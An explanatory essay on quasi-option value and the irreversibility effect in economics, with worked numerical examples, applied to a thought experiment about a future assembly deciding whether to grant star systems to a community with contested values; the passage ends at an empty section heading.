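# Quasi-option value and the irreversibility effect in decisions to exclude value systems from the future

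## What does it mean to admit or exclude a value system irreversibly?

Quasi-option value, a concept from environmental economics, is the value of expected information to someone who has not yet made an irreversible choice. Kenneth Arrow, Anthony Fisher and Claude Henry developed the idea in 1974 for decisions such as whether to build on wild land. The closely related irreversibility effect is the tendency of expected learning to favour the choice that leaves more options open later. A landowner who expects to know more next year has a reason, beyond the ordinary costs and benefits, not to clear the forest this year.

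A civilization may one day divide up resources far beyond its home planet, and some of the groups that ask for a share may hold values that the others find repugnant. The civilization would then have to decide whether to admit or exclude them. The irreversibility effect in economics favours whichever choice is easier to undo, but people who accept this result can still disagree about which choice that is.

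### An assembly and a claimant

Suppose a civilization is about to settle other star systems. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes several ways to allocate them, such as finders keepers, an auction, or some principled procedure. He adds that if star systems are easy to defend, the starting distribution could last indefinitely. Suppose also that the civilization has set up an assembly to hear claims and vote on who gets each of a thousand systems, and that most of the claims are uncontroversial.

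A community of several million people asks for ten systems. Its members believe that hardship gives life its worth, and they would found societies in which children still die of diseases that everyone else can cure. Most of the assembly find this abhorrent. They also know that earlier majorities were just as sure when they condemned some views and approved of some practices, including slavery, and that their descendants reversed those judgments. They put the chance that they are misjudging the community at one in ten.

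A *value system* is a set of final aims (aims pursued for their own sake) together with the people or other agents who would use resources to pursue them. The definition includes the agents because a creed with no living followers has no one to control resources on its behalf. A *share of the future* is lasting control over some part of the resources that a civilization will ever use. *Admission* gives a value system a share, and *exclusion* refuses it one. Exclusion in this sense is milder than persecution. An excluded community may still live, publish and vote within the civilization, but it has no lasting control over resources of its own.

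The assembly can make a *wrongful admission* or a *wrongful exclusion*, meaning one that the civilization would reject if it knew more. Because the standard is the civilization's own better-informed judgement, these definitions do not depend on whether moral truths exist apart from anyone's judgement. A later assembly might correct a wrongful admission by *recall*, taking back the share, and a wrongful exclusion by *late admission*, giving a share to a community that an earlier assembly refused.

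The assembly estimates that a vote to admit has a 90 percent chance of being wrong and a vote to exclude has a 10 percent chance. If the two errors were equally bad and nobody could learn more later, exclusion would clearly be the better choice. The open question is whether the prospect of learning more should change the vote.

### Refusal is final, or admission is

Some members argue that the assembly should admit the community because refusal is final. Once the assembly has given all thousand star systems to other claimants, it will have none left for the community if the refusal proves mistaken. If it grants the community ten systems, a later assembly could take them back. Their opponents argue that the assembly should refuse because admission is final. A community with ten systems can arm itself and multiply, but the assembly can give a share to a community with none whenever it changes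 its mind.

These arguments share a form but reach opposite conclusions. In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, MichaelA (2023) describes how the form appears in everyday strategy debates, where people argue that they should hold off on an action because it is irreversible and they can still take it later. MichaelA points out that both premises are matters of degree. An action's effects may fade or be reversed with effort, while postponing it usually reduces its benefits and may mean losing the chance to take it. Delay also helps only those who expect to know more later or expect the action itself to become more beneficial. The two parties in the assembly disagree about what a later assembly could undo, but both assume that it will be wiser about the community.

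Climate policy has seen nearly the same dispute. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, by the legal scholar Sunstein (2008), recounts how the judge Richard Posner defended early emissions cuts as buying an option, because greenhouse gases accumulate and some stay in the air for centuries. Others used the same theory to argue for spending less until more is known, because the capital that goes into cutting emissions can't be recovered either. Fisher himself thought that the abstract theory left the matter open. Sunstein concludes that regulators often face "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and have to compare the likelihood and size of the losses on every side. For the assembly, showing that one vote is hard to undo therefore settles very little until someone has examined the other vote as well.

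### The sense in which every act is irreversible

Both votes are irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs in one direction and no act can be undone. In Sunstein's example, someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Similarly, a five-year delay in drilling for oil loses those five years of supply. If the assembly refuses the community now and relents after two centuries, the community has lost two centuries in its ten systems. If it admits the community now and recalls the share after two centuries, it cannot bring back the children who died in the meantime.

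Spiekermann (2022), in *Irreversible loss*, argues that a sensible conception of irreversibility escapes the objection that this makes the notion empty. Ruhl (2007), in *More on Irreversibility and its Importance*, offers one such conception from the study of complex systems. Nobody can unwind time, but we can ask whether a disturbance has thrown a system so far off course that returning to approximately the same course is very difficult. Ruhl speaks of "high-resistance irreversibility" where the effort may exceed a society's capacity, and insists that the term is neutral, since a change that nobody can undo may be good.

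Whether admission is reversible then depends largely on how one describes it. A transfer of title to ten star systems might be easy to reverse, but permission for a generation of children to die young is not, because their deaths can't be undone. Recall and late admission change only who holds the title. The assembly must also count the losses that an error causes before it is corrected, but these follow from both wrongful admission and wrongful exclusion, so they don't show which decision about title is harder to reverse.

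### Lost flexibility and grave loss

People who worry about irreversible harm may be worried about different things. In the economic conception, as Sunstein presents it, an irreversible choice is a loss of flexibility. A firm cannot recover what it spends on advertising, and by spending now it gives up the chance to wait for information that might have changed its decision. It is therefore worth paying a premium, up to a point, to keep the choice open. In the other conception, which Sunstein draws from environmental ethics, an irreversible loss is the loss of something unique, such as a species, which neither money nor anything else can replace. This conception gives no way to calculate a premium. People can still make trade-offs under it, but they should recognise what kind of thing they are giving up.

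A harm's irreversibility is different from its seriousness. Permanence makes a serious harm worse, but losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, and people take no special precautions against it. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) proposes separate precautionary principles for irreversible and catastrophic risks: regulators should pay to keep their options open when harms are irreversible, and guard against the worst case when harms may be catastrophic.

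Members of the assembly can easily confuse these worries. "They will let children die" is a claim about how grave a wrongful admission would be. It belongs in the estimate of expected harm, where it may well be decisive, but it doesn't show that admission is hard to undo. Perhaps a later assembly could end the practice within a year. A member who favors admission may argue that the community is the only one of its kind and that the universe would be poorer without it. That is a reason against letting it die out even if nobody ever learns more about its values. Spiekermann likewise separates the prudential reason for keeping options open from the wish to see certain goods outlive oneself, and from duties to future generations. Only the loss of flexibility counts toward quasi-option value.

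Flexibility is also not always worth having. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast, and a constitution limits what later majorities can do. Sunstein calls the benefit of such constraints "precommitment value". An assembly that expects its successors to be greedier or more frightened than itself may have good reason to bind them.

### Impossible, costly, or never done

"Irreversible" can mean several things, even when it refers only to lost flexibility. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks what each applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. But scientific articles often leave the word undefined. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) examined 91 articles that made substantive use of the terms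 and found that about three quarters did not define them.

In the strictest sense, a change is irreversible if undoing it is physically impossible. Buhr and colleagues call this use "categorical", with extinction as the standard case, and contrast it with a "relative" use, in which a change is irreversible on some timescale that matters to people. Exclusion would be categorically irreversible if the community died out and left no record from which anyone could revive its way of life. Admission would be categorically irreversible if the community carried its resources beyond all reach. For relative irreversibility, the answer depends on the timescale. Two influential climate studies in the review contrast a "political" horizon of less than a century with an "ethical" one of 1,000 or 10,000 years. On the ethical horizon, a vote that nobody can reverse for three hundred years might still count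 as reversible. A share of the future could outlast both horizons.

More often a reversal is possible at a price. Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, wrote about choices facing a social movement, such as whether to ally itself with a political party. They define the reversibility of leaving state A for state B as the inverse of the direct cost of getting back:

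reversibility of A → B = 1 / (direct cost of B → A)

The direct cost of returning a built-up national park to nature includes demolition and replanting, but not the tax revenue lost when businesses have to leave. Where return is impossible, the cost is infinite and reversibility is zero. Dyeing a white cloth black is easy, but making it white again takes much more work, so the owner of a white cloth in effect has a choice of colours that the owner of a black cloth lacks. That choice is useful only to someone who doesn't yet know which colour is better but might find out.

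In their main cases, the status quo is easier to leave than to regain. The assembly's position is more awkward because its status quo, a stock of undivided star systems, will disappear whichever way it votes. It has to compare two new states, including how hard each would be to leave.

Schubert and Garfinkel also derive a consequence for repeated choices. Suppose every new assembly may reconsider an exclusion, no assembly can revoke a share once it is granted, and the chance of a vote to admit never falls below 1 percent per century. After 300 centuries, the probability that the community has received its share is at least 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. If expulsion were permanent instead and each assembly could vote for it, the community would tend to end up excluded. Repeated voting thus favours whichever outcome is permanent, whatever its merits. The argument fails if the civilization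 grows surer of its judgement, so that the chance of a reversal shrinks quickly enough from one century to the next.

A single cost figure leaves out some of what matters. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, places decisions on a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as its absolute end, and considers three variables: how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the decision, and whether anything can substitute for what was lost. The cost of revoking changes with time. Recall may be cheap in the year after the vote and ruinously expensive a thousand years later, and late admission may also become more expensive as other owners settle in. Whether a substitute exists depends on what one cares about. Ten other star systems can replace the ten the community first asked for if it only needs room,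 but not if it wanted a particular world that it holds sacred.

Finally, a reversal may be physically possible, and even cheap, yet never happen. Sunstein discusses a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about a law that requires US agencies to study environmental effects before they act. Breyer argued that courts should weigh the risk of letting a project start without such a study, because officials are reluctant to tear down what they have built. The same reluctance could prevent the removal of the community's new towns, or of other people's towns in the ten systems that the community never received.

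*What is lock in*, a survey of definitions by the group Formation Research, summarises the philosopher Toby Ord's three kinds of lasting dystopia, which suggest why nobody might act. People may dislike their world but fail to coordinate to change it. A small group may want it and enforce it on the rest. Or people may want it themselves and be mistaken. In that case they never see an error to correct, but the original vote was still wrongful if knowing more would lead them to reject it.

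### Lock-in and path-dependence

MacAskill is dissatisfied with the term "lock-in" because of cases like these. The term suggests a state that nobody can leave, but in some of the scenarios he thinks it should capture, those in power could change their views and alter society; "it's just that they won't."

*AGI and Lock-in*, a paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman on how advanced AI could make institutions last, gives the best available definition of lock-in. A feature of the world locks in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then, and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial probability afterwards. *Global value lock-in* applies this to the values of powerful actors. Before the lock-in, they might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset and are very unlikely to adopt any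 outside it.

Since the definition concerns probabilities, it doesn't require anything to stay the same. MacAskill imagines either the United States or China becoming dominant after the creation of superintelligent AI. The outcome of that contest would still have shaped the long run, even though the winner's system of government might later change dramatically. The survey from Formation Research instead defines lock-in as a feature staying stable for a long time. A society caught in an endless cycle of boom and bust could fail to meet that definition.

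"Notable" and "much smaller" have no sharp threshold, so there is no clear line between lock-in and the ordinary influence of the past on the future. MacAskill therefore prefers the term *persistent path-dependence*. An effect qualifies if it could easily have failed to occur, is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future.

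By this measure, either vote in the assembly could be a lock-in event. Suppose the community has an even chance of holding a share in the far future before the vote. If a vote to admit raises that chance to 98 percent and a vote to exclude lowers it to 2 percent, the two votes are equally final. If late admission is a real prospect, the chance after exclusion might be 30 percent, and exclusion would be a much weaker commitment than admission. If recall is a real prospect and late admission is not, the chance might be 70 percent after admission and 2 percent after exclusion, and the members who call refusal final would be right.

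## What did Arrow, Fisher and Henry prove?

In the early 1970s, economists who estimated the damage from pollution and building usually treated it as known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, examined what changes when the damage is uncertain. They showed that in some important cases uncertainty lowers the net benefit of an activity that harms the environment, so an efficient policy will generally restrict that activity somewhat. Their model concerns a tract of wild land that a planner can develop now, later or never.

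Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied planners who had to decide whether to preserve or destroy public forests in the path of a circular highway around Paris. He proved that planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value (the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities) will choose the irreversible option more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. This is the irreversibility effect. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that using expected values this way may look irrational, but says that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, had done it.

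In both cases, it is fairly clear which act is irreversible. In *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, Fisher and Krutilla (1983) give the example of the geysers in Yellowstone National Park, which could be kept for visitors or used for geothermal power. A legislature that reserves them for visitors can repeal its law if the country ever needs the energy badly enough. Power stations would draw off the superheated water until the underground pressure fell and the eruptions stopped, and no known technique could restart them. A company that builds too large a factory can't get its money back either, but Fisher and Krutilla regard most such losses as negligible for society as a whole. Neither choice before the assembly deciding on the ten star systems is as clearly irreversible as destroying the geysers.

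### The two-period model

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the original argument in a simple form. A planner chooses in each of two periods, the present and the future, whether to develop a tract of land. Development is irreversible, so land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The planner knows the benefits of each use of the land in the first period but not in the second. They also assume, mainly for convenience, that benefits rise in proportion to the area developed, which means that the planner always does best by developing either the whole tract or none of it.

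In one case, no news arrives between the periods, so the planner may as well make both choices at the start. In the other, the planner learns the true future benefits just before making the second choice. Fisher and Hanemann call it a very important assumption that this learning does not depend on what the planner does with the land. Their example is a wild plant whose medicinal value will emerge from research, not from clearing its habitat. The assumption is less natural for the assembly, which might learn more about a community by watching it govern than by turning it away.

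Let P be the future value of the land if it is still wild, D its future value if developed, and b the extra benefit in the first period from developing at once. E[ ] stands for expected value, and max for the larger of two numbers. The planner's choices in the first period are then worth:

- develop now: b + E[D]
- preserve now, with no learning to come: max(E[P], E[D])
- preserve now, with learning to come: E[max(P, D)]

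Developing now has the same value in both situations, because a planner who has already built has no use for the news. Learning can only affect the value of preserving. A planner who expects no news has to pick one use for the second period, and picks the one with the better average. A planner who expects news will see the actual values of P and D and then pick the better one. Quasi-option value is the difference:

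quasi-option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

This quantity is never negative. Someone who receives news can always ignore it and choose as they would have without it, so they can't expect to do worse. They do better whenever the news would change their choice. So the prospect of learning can turn a decision to develop now into a decision to wait, but never the reverse.

### A tract worth 100 or nothing

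Suppose developed land will be worth 60. Preserved land will be worth 100 if its plants turn out to have medical uses and 0 if they don't, and the planner thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Developing now adds 5 in the first period.

A planner who ignores learning develops the tract at once. Preserved land is worth 50 on average, less than the 60 from developing later, so this planner expects to develop the tract even after waiting. On that assumption, waiting yields 60 and developing at once yields 65.

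A planner who expects to learn the truth can wait, then keep the land wild and have 100 if the plants are useful, or develop it a period late and have 60 if they aren't. The average is 80, which is more than 65, so this planner waits. Quasi-option value is 80 − 60 = 20.

The general reason is Jensen's inequality, a theorem about curves that bend upwards. For any such curve, the average of its heights at several points is at least as great as its height at the average point. In this example, the curve shows the value of the planner's better option for each value of preserved land. It is flat at 60 until preserved land is worth 60, because below that the planner would rather develop, and then it rises. Its height is 60 when preserved land is worth 0 and 100 when preserved land is worth 100, so the average height is 80. But at the average value of preserved land, which is 50, the curve's height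 is only 60. The difference of 20 is the quasi-option value.

This does not depend on the planner's attitude to risk. The line bends because the planner can choose after hearing the news, and wider uncertainty makes that freedom more valuable. If the range narrowed so that preserved land would be worth either 80 or 20, its average value would still be 50, but quasi-option value would fall from 20 to 10. A risk-averse owner with no further choice to make would prefer the narrower range.

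### Why learning is worth 20 to one planner and 15 to another

Quasi-option value is 20 in the example, but learning raises the value of the best plan by only 15, from 65 to 80. The figures differ because they have different baselines. Quasi-option value compares waiting with news, worth 80, to waiting without news, worth 60. But a planner who expected no news would develop at once, which is worth 65, so the gain from learning is 15.

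The economist Michael Hanemann therefore described quasi-option value as a *conditional* value of information, meaning what information about future benefits is worth to someone who has not developed the land in the first period. Fisher and Hanemann suggest that one could measure it by asking a planner how much they would pay for that information, assuming they do not develop now. In the example, this planner should pay up to 20, while a planner still free to develop now should pay no more than 15.

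Fisher and Hanemann prove that the conditional value is always at least as large as the unconditional one. How far apart they are depends on the gain from developing at once, as the land example shows when that gain varies:

| Gain from developing now | Best plan without learning | Best plan with learning | Quasi-option value | Rise in the value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | wait (60) | wait (80) | 20 | 20 |
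| 5 | develop (65) | wait (80) | 20 | 15 |
| 25 | develop (85) | develop (85) | 20 | 0 |

In the bottom row the planner develops whether or not news is coming, so the news is worthless to them. Quasi-option value is still 20, because it measures what the news would be worth if they waited.

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, proves that developing now is best only if a project's net present value exceeds the sum of its quasi-option value and its "simple option value". Net present value, the usual test for a project, compares carrying it out now with never carrying it out. Suppose that the gain from developing now is 15. Developing now is worth 75 and keeping the land wild forever is worth 50 on average, so net present value is 25. Even without any news, someone who waits can develop next period and get 60 instead of 50, so the simple option value is 10. Adding the quasi-option value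 of 20 gives 30, which is more than 25, so it is better to wait. Waiting is worth 80, compared with 75 for developing now. A planner who compared net present value with quasi-option value alone would wrongly choose to build.

### The older option value

Arrow and Fisher put "quasi" in the name because economists already used "option value" for a different concept, which Fisher says Charles Cicchetti and Myrick Freeman developed in 1971. For example, a person may be unsure whether they will want to visit a park in the future. If they dislike risk, the most they would pay now to guarantee access may differ from the benefit they expect from visiting, and that difference is the older option value.

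This quantity depends on the person's risk aversion and involves no learning between decisions. It can also be negative, because paying a fixed amount for access one may never use is itself a gamble, and some people would face less risk by keeping the money. Quasi-option value doesn't require risk aversion and can't be negative. Many later authors, including Fisher and Hanemann, dropped the prefix, so readers of this literature have to check which concept "option value" refers to.

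### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem raises the standard that irreversible acts have to meet, but it still allows them. In the land example, a planner should develop at once if doing so adds more than 20. Fisher and Hanemann estimate how much the standard rises in a partly hypothetical case, based on a wild perennial relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Plant breeders might cross it with ordinary corn and spare farmers the cost of replanting every year, but only if its habitat survives. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25 percent chance that preservation yields any benefit and a 90 percent chance that development does. Expected future benefits are about $3.1 billion for development and $0.76 billion for preservation, and quasi-option value is $328 million.

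The planner should therefore leave the land undeveloped unless developing it now brings at least $328 million more in the first period than preserving it. Expected future benefits favour development by over $2 billion, but this gap does not affect the comparison, because a planner who waits can still develop in the second period and collect those benefits then, so waiting puts only the first period's gain at risk.

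Irreversibility alone does not create quasi-option value. An OECD chapter on the subject lists three necessary elements: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. If the planner will learn nothing, E[max(P, D)] equals max(E[P], E[D]) and quasi-option value is zero.

The same happens when news arrives but could not change the decision. If preserved land were going to be worth either 55 or 45, the planner would develop it whatever the news and gain nothing by waiting. Unreliable news can also be worthless. Suppose the planner in the original example gets only a forecast that is right 75 percent of the time, whether the plants are useful or not. After a favourable forecast, preserved land is worth 75 on average, so the planner keeps it wild. After an unfavourable one, the planner develops it. Waiting is then worth 67.5, slightly more than the 65 from developing now. If the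 forecast is right 65 percent of the time, waiting is worth 62.5, so the planner should develop now. At 60 percent or below, the planner would have no reason to prefer wild land even after a favourable forecast, and quasi-option value is zero.

Finally, the model assumes that development is the irreversible act, which is the point in dispute for the assembly. Its members think there is a 90 percent chance that exclusion is the right decision. Suppose they score the long run at 100 if the right decision about the ten star systems ends up in force, and at 0 if the wrong one does. Without learning, exclusion has an expected score of 90 and admission has one of 10. If a later assembly will know the truth and can still act on it, the expected score is 100. Whichever vote leaves the later assembly free to choose therefore has a quasi-option value of 10.

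If refusal is final and recall is easy, refusing is worth 90, and admitting is worth 100 minus the harm the community is expected to do before a recall. An assembly that is 90 percent sure the community should not have a share should then still give it one, unless it expects that harm to exceed 10. If admission is final and later admission is easy, admitting is worth 10, and refusing is worth 100 minus the expected harm of making a deserving community wait. The prospect of learning then only strengthens an already strong case for exclusion. Both calculations are favorable to learning, since they assume that the later assembly will certainly learn the truth and act on it. Later economists also found conditions under which the irreversibility effect fails even when it is clear which act is irreversible.

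### Do people behave this way?

The theorem concerns what a planner ought to do, so experiments can't refute it, but they can test whether people who expect to learn keep more options open. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, tested this with students. The data strongly supported Henry's prediction that students who expected more information would take less irreversible positions at the start. Rauchs and Willinger also talked informally with the students afterwards and ran a separate experiment on their attitudes to risk.

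The students may not have reasoned the way the model's planner does. In a companion paper, *Experiments on Sequential Decision-Making* (1996), Rauchs and Willinger tried to test the effect without assuming anything specific about how people decide. The results again fitted the prediction, but were also consistent with people not maximising expected utility. Staying flexible when new information is coming may therefore be more common than the kind of calculation that justifies it.

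Choosing a more flexible position is easier than judging exactly how long to wait. *Learning to wait* (2009) reports an experiment in which people decided when to pay a fixed cost for an irreversible investment whose value rose and fell at random. The best policy was to wait until the value exceeded the cost by a premium that depended on how the value tended to move and how likely the opportunity was to disappear. People invested at close to the right point on average when the correct premium was low, but too soon when it was higher, although they did wait for higher values in the treatments that called for them. With practice, they came close to the best policy.

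In *Real options in the laboratory*, Murphy, Andraszewicz and Knaus (2016) likewise found that people making a series of investment decisions departed from the policy with the highest expected value. The departures were consistent with risk aversion and with a tendency to give probabilities too much or too little weight. Murphy and colleagues still regard the theory as a useful guide to what an investment is worth, but they warn that those who teach or apply it should take into account that it sometimes goes against people's natural inclinations.

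## When does expected learning fail to favour the more flexible choice?

When a choice can take any size, the prospect of learning sometimes leads a rational planner to keep fewer options open. In the earlier examples, the planner developed the whole tract of land or none of it, and the assembly gave the community ten star systems or nothing. But a planner can also clear a third of a forest, and the assembly could offer two systems or seven.

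### All-or-nothing choices and divisible ones

The 1974 result needs few assumptions when the choice is all-or-nothing. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that a planner who would wait with poor information would also wait with better information, because better information can only add to the value of waiting. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, extends the proof to divisible choices with linear benefits, where the planner still does best by choosing one of the extremes.

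The proof doesn't cover a planner who does best by stopping partway. Whether a planner clears 40 percent of a forest or half of it, they can still use later information to decide what to do with the rest. Better information therefore makes both plans more valuable, and it favours the smaller clearing only if it adds more value to that plan.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, give a general test. Let x\* be the best first choice for a planner who expects to learn more, x\*\* the best first choice for one who expects to learn less, and x̂ the choice that leaves the most flexibility. The irreversibility effect holds if

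|x\* − x̂| ≤ |x\*\* − x̂|

A planner who expects to learn more makes a choice at least as close to the most flexible one as a planner who expects to learn less would. If a forest can't regrow, the most flexible choice is to clear none of it.

Many divisible choices pass the test. In one of Epstein's examples, a planner can pave farmland for highways now or later but can never turn a highway back into farmland. The benefits are additive, meaning that each period's benefits depend only on the amounts of farmland and highway in that period. Each further stretch of highway is worth less than the one before. Epstein proves that planners who expect better information later pave no more land at first than they otherwise would, and usually less. They pave the same amount if the additional information couldn't affect whether they later regret having paved too much.

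### Epstein's theorem

Today's choice may also change what later choices are worth, as when pollution accumulates. Epstein's theorem is the standard tool for such cases. Let x be the first choice, y the second, Z the unknown state of the world and p the planner's beliefs about Z when choosing y. If U is the planner's utility, the value of having chosen x is

J(x, p) = max over y of E[U(x, y, Z)], with the expectation taken under beliefs p

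Write Jₓ for the slope of J, the gain from choosing a slightly larger x. The theorem then has three parts:

- If Jₓ is concave in p (bends downwards), better information makes the best x smaller or leaves it unchanged.
- If Jₓ is convex in p (bends upwards), better information makes the best x larger or leaves it unchanged.
- If Jₓ is neither, some improvements in information raise x and others lower it.

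Better information doesn't change what the planner expects to believe on average, but it spreads the possible later beliefs further apart. A planner who now gives a claim even odds might move to 60 or 40 percent after a weak test, and to 90 or 10 percent after a strong one. By Jensen's inequality again, this wider spread raises the average of a convex function and lowers the average of a concave one. Better information therefore makes a larger x more attractive if the gain from a larger x is convex in beliefs.

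The theorem shows only whether x rises or falls. Whether that change is a move towards flexibility depends on whether higher or lower values of x are more flexible. Epstein's standard for better information is also strict, since one source counts as more informative than another only if every possible user would do at least as well with it.

### When flexibility is worth more to the ignorant

Freixas and Laffont (1984), in *On the Irreversibility Effect*, studied additive benefits without assuming that each further unit is worth less than the last. If B(x) is the first-period benefit, the irreversibility effect holds when B(x) + J(x, p) is strictly quasi-concave in x, meaning that the total rises until x reaches its best level and then falls.

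An invented example shows what can happen otherwise. A town must reserve land for flood defences before it knows whether the main danger is the river or heavy rain. It thinks the two are equally likely. A small plot has room only for a wall. A large plot costs 1 more and has room for either a wall or a wide basin. A basin is worth 8 whichever the danger is. If the danger is the river, a wall is worth 10 and building nothing is worth 0. If the danger is rain, a wall traps the water and is worth 0, while building nothing is worth 10.

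If the town expects no news, it reserves the large plot, which is worth 8 − 1 = 7 because the town can build the basin, while the small plot is worth 5 on average. If it will learn the truth before building, the small plot is worth 10, since the town will build the wall exactly when it helps, and the large plot is worth 9. The town that expects to learn therefore reserves less land and keeps fewer options open, because the additional option is a compromise that only an uninformed town would use. If the danger is rain, the values have two peaks, going from 10 to 0 to 8 as the town builds on more land.

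### Saving less because news is coming

In another of Epstein's cases, the irreversibility effect fails even though the objective has a single peak. A person spends their wealth over three periods. Spending in the first period is irreversible, so the most flexible choice is to save everything. Money saved from the second period to the third earns an uncertain return, and the person may learn something about that return before the second period.

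Suppose that the person has 100, that savings earn nothing at first, and that money put aside for the last period will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. The table shows how much the person saves in the first period, for three ways of valuing an amount of spending c:

| Utility of spending c | Prudence divided by risk aversion | Saved with no news coming | Saved with full news coming |
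|---|---|---|---|
| √c | 3 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| log c | 2 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| −1/c | 1.5 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

In the bottom row, the prospect of learning leads the person to spend slightly more in the first period. This person badly wants to avoid a poor last period. Without news about the return, they will save 59 percent of what remains in the second period. With news, they will save two thirds if the return is bad and one third if it is good, which protects them better from the worst outcome and gives them less reason to save in the first period. The person in the top row minds uneven spending less, and saves more to take advantage of a good return.

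The second column of the table uses two measures from the economics of risk. For a utility function v, with v′, v″ and v‴ as its first three derivatives:

- absolute risk aversion: A = −v″/v′
- absolute prudence: P = −v‴/v″

Risk aversion (A) measures how quickly additional spending loses value, and therefore how much a person dislikes a gamble. Prudence (P) measures how strongly a person wants to save when their future income becomes riskier. For v = √c, A is 1/(2c) and P is 3/(2c), so prudence is three times risk aversion.

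Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, show why this ratio matters. They model a society consuming a good that may prove toxic, where damage depends on accumulated consumption. They prove that for small risks, and for risks with only two possible outcomes, better information reduces early consumption if prudence is more than twice risk aversion and increases it if prudence is less than that. Better information lets the society make better use of the good later, so it worries less about the future and consumes more now. But later consumption will also vary more with what the society learns, and a prudent society prepares for that variation by consuming less now.

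These results assume that society can remove a toxic stock at will. Gollier and colleagues then add the constraint that it can't, which reinforces caution in societies whose prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. In a simulation with a square-root-type utility function, moving from no information to a message that makes one outcome 70 percent likely cuts early consumption from 10 to 4 without the constraint, and from 10 to less than 2 with it. With more risk aversion, as in the table's bottom row, the effects of information and the constraint conflict. Slightly better information then reduces early consumption a little, but further improvements raise it again.

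For simple power functions like those in the table, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion (A multiplied by c) is below 1. Gollier and colleagues cite estimates ranging from 0.1 to 100, so the condition could easily fail in practice.

### Are the exceptions rare?

Narain and colleagues reply that economists have given up too much of the original result. They mainly argue that the conditions of Freixas and Laffont and of Gollier and colleagues are sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary. They slightly change Freixas and Laffont's own numerical example so that the effect returns, even though the objective still has more than one peak.

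Narain and colleagues disagree with Gollier and colleagues partly over the word "necessary". Gollier and colleagues mean that their condition is needed to guarantee more caution after *every* possible improvement in information. This can be true even if, as Narain and colleagues argue, a particular improvement may lead to more caution where the condition fails. A planner who knows what kind of news to expect can work out that case directly, but a planner who knows only that some news will come needs the guarantee.

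Narain and colleagues also reject one of Epstein's apparent exceptions, in which a firm buys machinery before it learns the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. Better information leads the firm to buy less machinery if workers can easily replace machines, and more if they can't. Epstein considered this response ambiguous. Narain and colleagues measure flexibility by the range of output the firm can still produce. By this measure, the most flexible amount of machinery changes in the same way, so the firm moves towards flexibility in both cases.

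They accept two real violations, objectives with more than one peak and the savings problem, but consider both unusual. They trace the savings violation to the usual utility functions, which use one number for both a person's dislike of risk and their dislike of uneven spending over time. In simulations that separated the two, expected learning reduced saving only when people were unwilling to shift spending between periods, whether their risk aversion was high or low. The irreversibility effect therefore holds in this problem for someone who cares mainly about total spending over time.

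Salanié and Treich (2009) conclude in *Option Value and Flexibility* that, for most payoff functions, whether expected learning favours the more flexible choice depends on the details of the beliefs and the news. It may not do so even in Arrow and Fisher's forest example if the planner can cut any fraction of the forest. The effect holds if regrowing trees is impossible, but Salanié and Treich replace that absolute limit with costs that rise smoothly as the planner approaches it. If those costs are quadratic, expected learning does not change how much the planner cuts at first. Other cost curves can make the planner cut more or less. This matters for the assembly because recalling a share may be expensive without being impossible.

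### Global warming

Climate policy is harder to dismiss as an unusual case. *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (Ulph and Ulph, 1997) shows that even the simplest model of the problem meets neither of the conditions under which Epstein's theorem gives a definite answer. The theorem therefore does not support the inference many economists drew from the 1974 result, that because greenhouse gases accumulate, governments should cut emissions more if they expect to learn more.

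In a model of this kind, the planner chooses emissions a now and b later, and the damage depends on their sum and on an unknown severity x. Suppose that emitting a units in either period brings a benefit of 12a − a²/2, and that the damage is x(a + b)²/2. Severity is 4 with a probability of one quarter and 0 otherwise, so its average is 1. The best level of emissions in the first period is then:

- 4 if the planner will learn nothing
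- 6 if the planner will learn the severity but can't remove gas
- 8 if the planner will learn the severity and can remove gas at a cost

Irreversibility makes the planner more careful, lowering first-period emissions from 8 to 6, but in this example the prospect of learning has a stronger effect in the opposite direction. A planner who expects no news emits 4 units in each period. One who expects news can emit more now and stop completely later if the news is bad. After bad news, the planner regrets not being able to remove some of the gas, but still does better on average by starting with 6.

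Epstein's theorem is inconclusive here because these influences have opposite effects on how the slope Jₓ curves with beliefs. Jₓ is convex as long as the planner would still emit something later, but concave at the point where the planner would start to prefer negative emissions.

The result depends on the shape of the benefit and damage functions. Salanié and Treich confirm that learning raises early emissions if both are quadratic, as they are here. Learning makes no difference with suitably chosen logarithmic functions, and it lowers emissions with square-root functions. In the working-paper version of their article, Ulph and Ulph used more realistic numbers by adapting an existing empirical model of warming. For most parameter values, the prospect of better information was a reason to cut emissions less now. The expected damage may still justify deep cuts, whether or not anyone learns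 more.

### Choosing the size of a share

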